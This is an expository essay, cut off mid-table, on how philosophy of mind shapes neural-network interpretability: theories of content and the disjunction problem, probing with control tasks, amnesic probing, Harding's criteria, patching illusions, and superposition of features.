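# How ideas from the philosophy of mind have shaped research on interpreting neural networks

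## Representation, content and the methods used to look inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a human can understand, what an artificial neural network is doing. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers using examples, so a network can work very well without its builders being able to say how. *Mechanistic* interpretability examines the network's internal workings, whereas behavioural approaches study only its inputs and outputs.

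Interpretability researchers routinely write that a network represents cats, knows that Paris is in France or has a model of the world. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were arguing over those words long before the field existed, and some of them now want to influence how it uses them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should treat philosophy as an ongoing partner. They complain, among other things, that researchers use "feature" for two different things.

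### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The program adds each prediction to the text, and the model then predicts again.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described the basic parts of a network in terms that still apply. A network consists of units, each holding a number called its activation, and connections, each with a strength called its weight. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) gives the total input to unit j as xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ, where yᵢ is the activation of unit i and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. The unit then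 converts this total to a number between 0 and 1 using the function y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Present-day language models use other functions and have extra machinery that lets the computation at one word draw on earlier words, but most of their computation is still multiplying by weights and adding.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the final predictions. Training supplies the right answer only at the output, and as Smolensky pointed out, nobody specifies the values of the units in between. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

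When a model reads a word, a layer with 4,000 units produces a list of 4,000 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A *direction* is a line through this space. The sum of the products of matching entries, **a** · **d** = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, measures how far a list of activations **a** lies along a direction **d**. If this sum is high when the text is about cats and low when it is not, researchers would call **d** a cat direction and say that it is active on cat text. No single unit has to specialise in cats for this to happen. Early work on image networks looked for one unit per visual attribute, but Williams and colleagues note that many researchers now expect a network to represent each attribute as a direction spread over many units, with a large number of these directions nearly perpendicular to one another.

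One way to find the cat direction is to train a *probe*, a simple model that reads a property off the activations. The researcher collects passages about cats and passages about other things, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear probe by searching for a direction **d** and a threshold that separate the cat passages from the rest. If the probe also sorts passages that were not used in training, the layer contains information about cats in a form that is easy to read. Researchers have to choose a property before they train a probe, whereas sparse autoencoders, a later method, search for directions without one.

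In an *intervention*, a researcher changes something inside the network and records what the network then does. Ablation removes a unit or a direction, for example by setting **a** · **d** to zero. Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, the researcher saves a layer's activations on a sentence about a cat, writes them into a run on the same sentence with "dog" in place of "cat", and checks whether the continuation now fits a cat. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, so that **a** becomes **a** + α**d**. If a model writing about gardening switches to cats when α is increased, the direction has some influence on whether the model writes about cats.

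### Vehicle and content

In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activity inside a network, a usage that does no harm in engineering. Philosophers use the term more strictly: Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept both usages and object only when someone measures a representation in the loose sense and then draws conclusions that require the strict one.

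A representation in the strict sense has a *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, and a *content*, which is what it represents. In the running example, the vehicle is activity along a certain direction in a certain layer, and the content is cats. The size of that activity and its effects on later layers are properties of the vehicle, not of cats. Researchers regularly blur this distinction by using "feature" for both the direction in the model and the property in the text.

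Distinguishing a representation's content from the vehicle that carries it separates two research questions, and answering one may leave the other unanswered. The first is which contents a model represents, such as whether it carries information about causes and effects among real things or only about which words tend to occur together. The second is how vehicles carry those contents, including whether a given content sits on a single unit or on a direction, and how the vehicles for *Paris* and *France* combine into a vehicle for the fact that Paris is in France.

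The philosopher Manolo Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, divides the philosophical problem in a related way, into questions of status and content. The question of status is what makes some internal states representations at all, when nobody thinks the colour of a neuron is one. The question of content is why a representation represents one thing and not another, for example why the activity of "place cells" in the brain represents places and not days of the week. Martínez adds that any good answer must allow for representations to be wrong, as when a jay misremembers where it hid its food. If a state could never count as a mistake, it would be hard to see what calling it a representation added.

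### What makes a state about cats

The condition about error is harder to meet than it looks. On a toy theory that Martínez sets up, and says nobody has endorsed, a state represents whatever causes it. If the cat direction becomes active on a passage about a ferret asleep on a windowsill, the theory implies that the direction represents "cats or windowsill ferrets" and that the model has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Landau and Keren illustrate it with a brain state that is normally caused by dogs but also by a horse in poor light. A second difficulty is to explain why the state represents the dog rather than the reflected light or the image on the retina, which come between the dog and the brain state and are also causes of it.

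A *theory of content* is an account of what makes a vehicle represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have proposed five main kinds.

On the informational view, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge of a particular tilt is present, and on this view they represent such edges for that reason. Similarly, a direction in a network's activations represents cats if its activity reliably correlates with text about cats.

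Use-based theories hold that a state represents what it leads the system to deal with, so the evidence for what it represents is in the state's effects. On this view, the cat direction represents cats if its activity drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats.

Historical, or functional, theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that it has this function because tracking that thing brought success in the past. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping is its function. If training strengthened the cat direction because tracking cats improved the model's predictions, then the direction is in error when it activates for a ferret.

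On the structural correspondence view, a set of states represents a domain when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The cat direction would get its content partly from being close to the direction for dogs and far from the one for tax law.

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what it does. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett based interpretation on behaviour, while David Lewis let the interpreter use all the physical facts. On this view, content belongs primarily to the whole system, and a direction in a network's activation space has content only through its role in that system.

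Function-based theories face a well-known difficulty that also applies to machines. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a human being produced by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has the right organisation but no history, so on the classical version of the theory, which appeals to evolution, his states represent nothing. A language model has no evolutionary past either. Landau and Keren favour the reply of Nicholas Shea, who agrees that Swampman's states represent nothing at first but holds that they acquire content as he learns from success and failure. If learning can supply functions, a trained network is in a much better position to have states with content than a newly formed Swampman.

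Two of the five theories correspond closely to the laboratory methods, as the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers test for information when they ask which inputs make a unit or direction active, as they do with probes. They test for use when they intervene to change the activity and watch the output. Most people who run these experiments do not present them as tests of a philosophical theory, but they need one to conclude that a model represents cats because a probe for cats works.

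The two tests can give different results. Martínez gives the example of a tree stump. An onlooker can read the tree's age from the number of rings, but nothing in the tree reads it. A researcher with a probe is in the onlooker's position. The probe may pick out passages about cats almost perfectly even though ablating the direction doesn't change what the model writes. In that case the information is present, but the model appears not to use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also contains the warning that decoding information from a network does not establish that the network uses it.

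Interventions have the opposite weakness. If steering along a direction makes a network talk about cats, Chalmers calls this "some evidence" that the direction represents cats. But the result would look much the same if the direction represented pets, or the word "cat". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to check whether the direction is active on inputs about dogs, or on a text about cats that never uses the word. Chalmers reports that many philosophers believe neither information nor use is enough alone to determine content. Correlation works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several contents possible. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives this kind of gap as part of the reason philosophers also appealed to a system's history. Probes and interventions both examine the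 trained network, so evidence about its history has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data.

Researchers also compare the internal structure of different models, but they dispute what the similarities show. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which large models of different kinds converge because they all approximate one underlying reality. To measure alignment, they computed how similar many pairs of inputs were inside one model and inside another, then checked whether the two sets of similarities agreed. Agreement grew as models got bigger and better, even between models of text and models of images. Landau and Keren reply that such a measure compares the arrangement of states in two systems and cannot show what any of the states is about. They also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the room for accidental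 correlations grows with the size of the models. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some local alignment remained.

Landau and Keren take this result to show that Fodor's disjunction problem has practical consequences. That inference seems too quick to me. Better statistics can remove an accidental correlation, but the ferret on the windowsill would still pose Fodor's problem even if every correlation were real.

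### The connectionist debates of the 1980s

Researchers were asking what the parts of a network represent before interpretability existed. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists known as connectionists proposed neural networks as models of the mind. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways for a network to represent things. In a local scheme, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A distributed scheme lets a network generalise without an extra mechanism. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect similar patterns, so it becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions.

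Hinton's paper of the same year contains something close to an interpretability study. He trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the right relatives. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. He then examined the weights into the six units that encoded the first person. One unit mainly separated English from Italian, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family, although neither generation nor branch was labelled in the training data.

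Hinton left open whether the network had the concept of a generation or of being old. He wanted to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" such a word, and suggested that one could simply list the people for whom a unit is active. In later terms, he reported the information a unit carried without assigning it a content.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of connectionism, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn agreed with the connectionists that minds contain representations but disagreed about how those representations are structured. In a classical computer, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", and the machine can use this to infer "A" from "A&B". In a diagram of a connectionist network, one node is labelled "A&B" and another "A", and only a causal link connects them. Changing the labels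 would not change how the network runs. The same is true of the label "cat" on a direction in a language model, so researchers need separate evidence that the label is correct.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that structure explains *systematicity*. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This is expected if thoughts have parts that can change places, but unexplained if each thought is a separate node. Treating a thought as a set of small features doesn't solve the problem, because the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} fits both the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally and the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. They accepted that a network could implement a classical machine, but then the classical theory would be the theory of the mind and the network would only be its hardware.

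Hinton and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They described distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, but said the implementation had powerful properties of its own. Smolensky conceded less. He argued that the activities of single units are "subsymbols", finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use, and that the exact laws hold at that level, while descriptions in terms of symbols and rules are approximations. Connectionists, including Chalmers, then built several models to answer the systematicity challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that it was generally unclear whether the models met it. The problem of representing who loves whom has since come up in language models. Chalmers describes experiments by Feng and Steinhardt in which the vectors for two items that belong together, such as a person and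 the country they live in, share values in a special "binding subspace".

For this exchange and every later case in which interpretability researchers adopted an idea from philosophy, we can ask what the idea clarified and what it assumed without argument. Distributed representation made it clear that a concept can have a vehicle without having its own unit. But connectionists labeled the nodes in their diagrams as though knowing when a node was active were enough to know what it represented.

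## When a network counts as representing something: probing experiments

Connectionists labelled a node by whatever made it active, and researchers continued this practice with large networks. Probes let them label a whole layer at once and gave each label an accuracy score. From about 2019, experiments began to show that a probe can score very well on a property that the network does not represent in the strict sense, because no state in the network has the function of standing for that property.

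### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image network to predict the picture's category, without letting the probes affect the network. In ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, the probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error rate fell almost steadily with depth and reached 31% near the output.

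Alain and Bengio described probing as a way to ask whether part of a model contains any information about some factor. Taken literally, that question has an uninteresting answer. The mutual information I(X;Y) between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be whether a photograph shows a lion, Y the activations at one layer and Z the activations at the next. As they note, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), because the network computes Z from Y alone. The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about whether there is a lion as any later layer does. Later layers can improve only the form of that information, making it easier for a linear classifier to use.

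Some of this improvement doesn't require training, since an untrained network can also make a property easier to read. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% while all the weights were still random.

### Control tasks

Probes are trained models too, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of the score came from the probe's own learning. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a standard set of 45 tags. They then built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag from the same set. If "dog" was assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the data counted as a past-tense verb. These assignments were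 random and played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

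The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Hewitt and Liang also used a probe of that size to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, and it did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but less selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

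That last explanation points to a weakness in the method. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, but they depend on which word is present, and the activations carry that information. This may have affected a result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which describes a probe that works by prompting the model itself. The probe reached 74.5% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone.

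Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. Researchers also adapt controls to the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well merely by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

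According to the 2026 review, high selectivity shows that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is true only in the loose sense of "representation", since the network may not use the information.

### Information the network does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a property could not help them with their task, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In one version, the researchers trained a network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these 69,652 pairs, it could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a second network of the same design on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both networks for tense.

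In one design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network that didn't need tense for its task and 82.9% on the one that did. Guessing would have scored 50%. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors, which the researchers had loaded into the networks before training. In a further experiment on the full data, they started the same design from random vectors instead, and accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. A probe can thus detect information that a network got from earlier training, or encoded by accident, as easily as information it relies on.

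The next step was to remove the information and test whether the network's predictions got worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts with a linear probe for the property and removes from the activations every direction the probe uses. If **W** is the probe's weight matrix and **P** is the projection that removes those directions, then **WPh** = 0 for any activations **h**. A new probe may still find the property in what is left, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's last step then predicts words from the reduced activations. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions.

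| Deleted property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

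Deleting information about parts of speech harmed BERT's performance far more than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used that information. A probe could also find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but deleting that information did no harm.

The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker than it looks. The procedure removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing that many at random harmed word prediction almost as much. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. This restored word prediction when parts of speech had been deleted but not when dependencies had, so deleting dependencies must have removed other information too.

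The finding that BERT did not use information about where phrases start is also limited to the layer and setting tested. In those tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting this information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did. They also suggested that earlier layers might already have used the information.

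### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and stated each as something an experimenter could test. Let *D* be a task, meaning a set of inputs and a way to score the outputs, and let *h(D)* be the activations at some place in the network over all those inputs. These activations represent a property *Z* if they meet three criteria:

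- **Information:** *h(D)* bears information about *Z*.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform *D*.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations on a single input could, at least in principle, get *Z* wrong.

Harding tests for information with a probe. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before looking at the activations and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On average, a probe's loss on new inputs cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations contain a good deal of information about Z. But raw text or pixels could also meet this criterion, so whether the activations represent Z depends mostly on the other two criteria.

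To test whether a network uses its information about *Z*, the experimenter has to reduce the information available to the later layers, but nobody knows how those layers extract it. Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for them. The experimenter considers every successful probe *g* that is a plausible proxy for the later layers, and looks for a change *a* to the activations *h* that makes all of these probes less certain about *Z*, so that H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)). The change must also leave probes' predictions about every other property roughly the same. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information about *Z*.

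The test for misrepresentation is similar, except that the experimenter moves the probes' predictions towards the true label. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, shifting the activations towards "noun", and changing nothing else, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

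No real experiment can try every probe or protect every other property, and Harding presents the tests as ideals that experiments approach to different degrees. The tests still help identify what is wrong with a particular method. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, removes only what linear probes can read, and a more flexible probe can sometimes still recover the property. If the later layers read the property in the same flexible way, the deletion will have no effect and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

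Deleting a direction can also remove too much. Suppose one probe reads the hypothesised property along a direction **d** of length 1, and another reads a different property along **e**. Deleting **d** turns the activations **h** into **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**. The reading along **e** falls by (**h** · **d**)(**e** · **d**), which is zero for every input only if the two directions are perpendicular. A network that encodes more properties than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions perpendicular. If performance drops, the cause may be the loss of the hypothesised property or the change to the one that overlaps with it. Removing random directions as a comparison cannot show which, because random directions have no special tendency to overlap with the second property.

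Harding accepts that if no intervention can change one property without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent, an experimental version of Fodor's disjunction problem.

### "The key to the cabinets are"

Suppose a language model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A state in the model may misrepresent the subject as plural, or it may be noisy and only weakly indicate singular or plural. The state may also correctly represent the subject as singular, while later layers use the grammatical number of "cabinets" instead, a mistake people also make.

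The researcher first trains probes for the grammatical number of the subject. The training sentences have to include "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinet" as well as cases where both nouns match. Otherwise a probe could succeed by reading the number of the nearest noun. The researcher then applies the probes to the faulty sentence. If they all confidently predict "plural", that favours misrepresentation. Predictions near 50% suggest noise, and a confident "singular" suggests that the mistake happens later.

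One sentence would prove little, so the researcher should repeat this with many others of the same form. Noise would push the predictions in both directions, whereas a systematic misrepresentation would make them match the nearby noun and would also produce errors such as "the keys to the cabinet is".

The researcher then intervenes by shifting the state towards "singular", checks that the readings from probes for the number of "cabinets" haven't changed, and sees whether "is" becomes more likely than "are". A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the model switched to "opened" instead, which fits a singular or a plural subject, the intervention would probably have altered something other than number.

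Harding's test alone does not separate misrepresentation from noise. If the probes put the chance of a singular subject at only 55%, raising that to 100% would also improve the output, and the original state would count as a misrepresentation under her definition. The confident wrong reading at the first step is therefore essential. Other behaviour that depends on number could provide further evidence. For example, a model that represents the key as plural should also tend to refer to it later as "them".

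That last check resembles a criticism of Harding that Yetman (2025) makes in *Representation in large language models*. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner finds the way between any two places in the city, not just on one route. He therefore ties representation to robust behaviour concerning a feature across many tasks, rather than to one task at a time as Harding does. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

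Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. Harding wants it included because correct representation is supposed to explain success and incorrect representation failure. But someone who holds an accurate map upside down will fail reliably, and a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets everything else wrong. These examples show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success and that success doesn't require overall accuracy, but not that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. Calling the first map accurate and the second mostly inaccurate already presupposes a standard of correctness.

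### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Patching is less drastic than deletion, and a researcher can patch the reading along a single direction instead of a whole layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) showed that the output can change to match the run that supplied the reading even if the network does not store the relevant variable there. Williams and colleagues count the paper among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability.

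A network with three units shows how the illusion works. Given a number *x*, it sets the units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals *x* and comes from the third unit. The first unit also holds *x*, but it has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 3 changes the activations from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch uses information from the first unit, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. The third unit, which determines the output on ordinary inputs, still holds 3. Yet the output is what one would see if the network stored *x* along the patched direction.

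Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models, both when the model had to work out which of two people received something and when it recalled facts. They did not reject patching, and they gave an example where it found a direction the model does seem to use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered some good explanations. Even the right direction, if it spreads over many units, can easily include a part that has no effect on later layers. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

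Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, the three-unit network shows that the right kind of change in output is not enough. Harding's conditions would rule out the mistake, because they require every plausible probe to register the intervention, and a probe on the third unit would still read 3. But a researcher would have to think of training that probe. It would also help to check whether the patched activations resemble any that the network produces on its own. In the example they do not, because the second unit is never 1 on an ordinary input.

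### Whether activations can settle content

All of these tests examine the inside of the network. *Externalists* hold that the content of a state depends partly on its links to things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. Suppose that people on both planets, before either had any chemistry, wrote exactly the same texts, and that someone trained the same language model on each collection. The two models would have identical weights and activations, so every probe and intervention would give the same results. If the "water" direction represents water in one model and the other liquid in the other, researchers could not detect the difference from activations alone.

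This difficulty arises when researchers claim that a model represents things outside the text, such as cats, risks or cities. It does not arise for the number of a grammatical subject, which they can check in the text itself. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the weights and the calculations, which do not help. It then explains that the developers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human assessors. With other training data, the same starting program could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation or favourite films.

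Cappelen and Dever argue that the output's causal history gives it its content. They also think existing externalist theories fit humans too closely, and that philosophers need more abstract versions before applying them to machines. But SmartCredit's training history is consistent with more than one content. The developers rewarded it for matching what assessors had said, so "550" might represent Lucie's creditworthiness or only the verdict an assessor would have given.

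The same question arises for a model that has learned only from text. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, asks how such a model's states could be about the world without depending on human readers for their meaning. Their answer combines the informational and historical theories of content: a state must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. Text can supply the information, since cats partly cause what people write about cats. The function is harder to establish, because a model that learns to predict the next word succeeds by tracking words.

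Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models can acquire functions involving the world in two ways. The first is through further training on human judgements of a model's answers, which developers usually carry out after the initial training. If people prefer true answers, the model's success then depends on how things are in the world. The second is through prediction alone, which may be enough in limited domains, as perhaps in models trained on the moves of a board game. On this view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for acquiring such functions. But the argument about human judgements faces the same objection as SmartCredit. People can reward only what seems true to them, so the model may acquire the function of tracking their opinions. Which function it acquires would depend on how often truth and opinion diverged in training, and which was rewarded when they did.

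An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), which Yetman discusses, shows what a model can learn from text without such links. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes computers use for colours, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. In another version, they rotated the whole colour space, so that every name went with a wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%.

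Yetman takes this as evidence that the model had learned the structure of the colour space and was not looking up memorised pairs. The result also suggests that structure alone does not determine which code stands for which colour. The model could apply the relations among colours equally well to the right codes and the wrong ones, and the examples in the prompt determined which code went with red.

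## Features: from neurons that detect things to sparse autoencoders

Probes test only for properties that researchers already have in mind. To learn everything a network represents, researchers also have to discover the properties, which requires some idea of what the units of representation are. Interpretability researchers call these units *features*. They took the word from neuroscience, where people had long argued about how many neurons it takes to represent one thing.

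### Feature detectors and the grandmother cell

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres from a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects and to little else. Around the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists called such cells feature detectors and thought that later cells combine the signals of earlier ones to detect more complicated things. At its extreme, this idea implies a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Lettvin invented the "grandmother cell" as a joke for a lecture in about 1969, and neuroscientists later debated the idea seriously.

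Critics objected that there are far more possible combinations of things than neurons, and that the death of one cell shouldn't make anyone forget their grandmother. But researchers kept finding very selective cells. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to photographs of other people. They had shown the patient fewer than a hundred pictures, so the neuron might also have responded to many things they didn't test.

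The usual alternative to a grandmother cell is a distributed code, a term that covers two strategies: splitting things into independent parts, and packing more things into a network than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) separates them using an example from neuroscience with sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours each. A local code needs sixteen neurons, including one for red triangles. A code that splits each item into shape and colour needs only eight, four for the shapes and four for the colours. A binary code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, but it has no neuron for red and cannot show two items at once. Interpretability researchers came to believe that networks use both strategies.

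### Curve detectors, and a neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied the feature-detector approach to InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It made three claims, modelled on Theodor Schwann's 1839 theory of cells: features are the "fundamental unit" of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper called these claims speculative and noted that one of Schwann's three had turned out to be badly wrong.

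Olah and colleagues' strongest example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. They also collected the photographs that activated the neuron most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated the photographs. As the rotation made one neuron less active, the neuron for the next angle became more active. Several of these checks are classic methods of visual neuroscience. They also ran checks that are much harder to do in a brain. They worked out from a neuron's incoming weights how it detected curves, and found that neurons in later layers used its output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights by hand and got a similar detector.

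This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it covers both what activates the neuron and what its activity is for. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out the neuron sometimes responding to something else. It also does not settle whether such a response would be an error or part of what the neuron represents.

Other neurons, which researchers call *polysemantic*, responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images generated for it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it apparently wasn't detecting something that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

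Fodor's disjunction problem seems to arise literally here, since the neuron looks like a detector of "cats or cars". Researchers responded by changing their view of which part of the network is the vehicle. Elsewhere in InceptionV1, one layer had a neuron for cars alone, and the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition*. If the vehicle for cars is a direction across many neurons, no neuron has to mean "dogs or cars", because each helps represent several things. This removes the disjunctions that come from interpreting neurons one at a time, but it doesn't settle what is represented by the direction, whose content could also be disjunctive.

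### Three features in two dimensions

To show that superposition can occur, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on invented data. The input **x** is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, meaning a property of the input. The network compresses **x** into a shorter list of *m* numbers, **h** = W**x**, and is trained to reconstruct **x** from **h** as **x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**). Each column of W is the direction for one feature, **b** is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

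Take three features and two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: **w**₁ = (1, 0), **w**₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and **w**₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). The network reads each feature by multiplying **h** with its direction. The product of any two different directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the others. With the constants **b** at zero, the results are:

| Features active at strength 1 | Readings | After ReLU |
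|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

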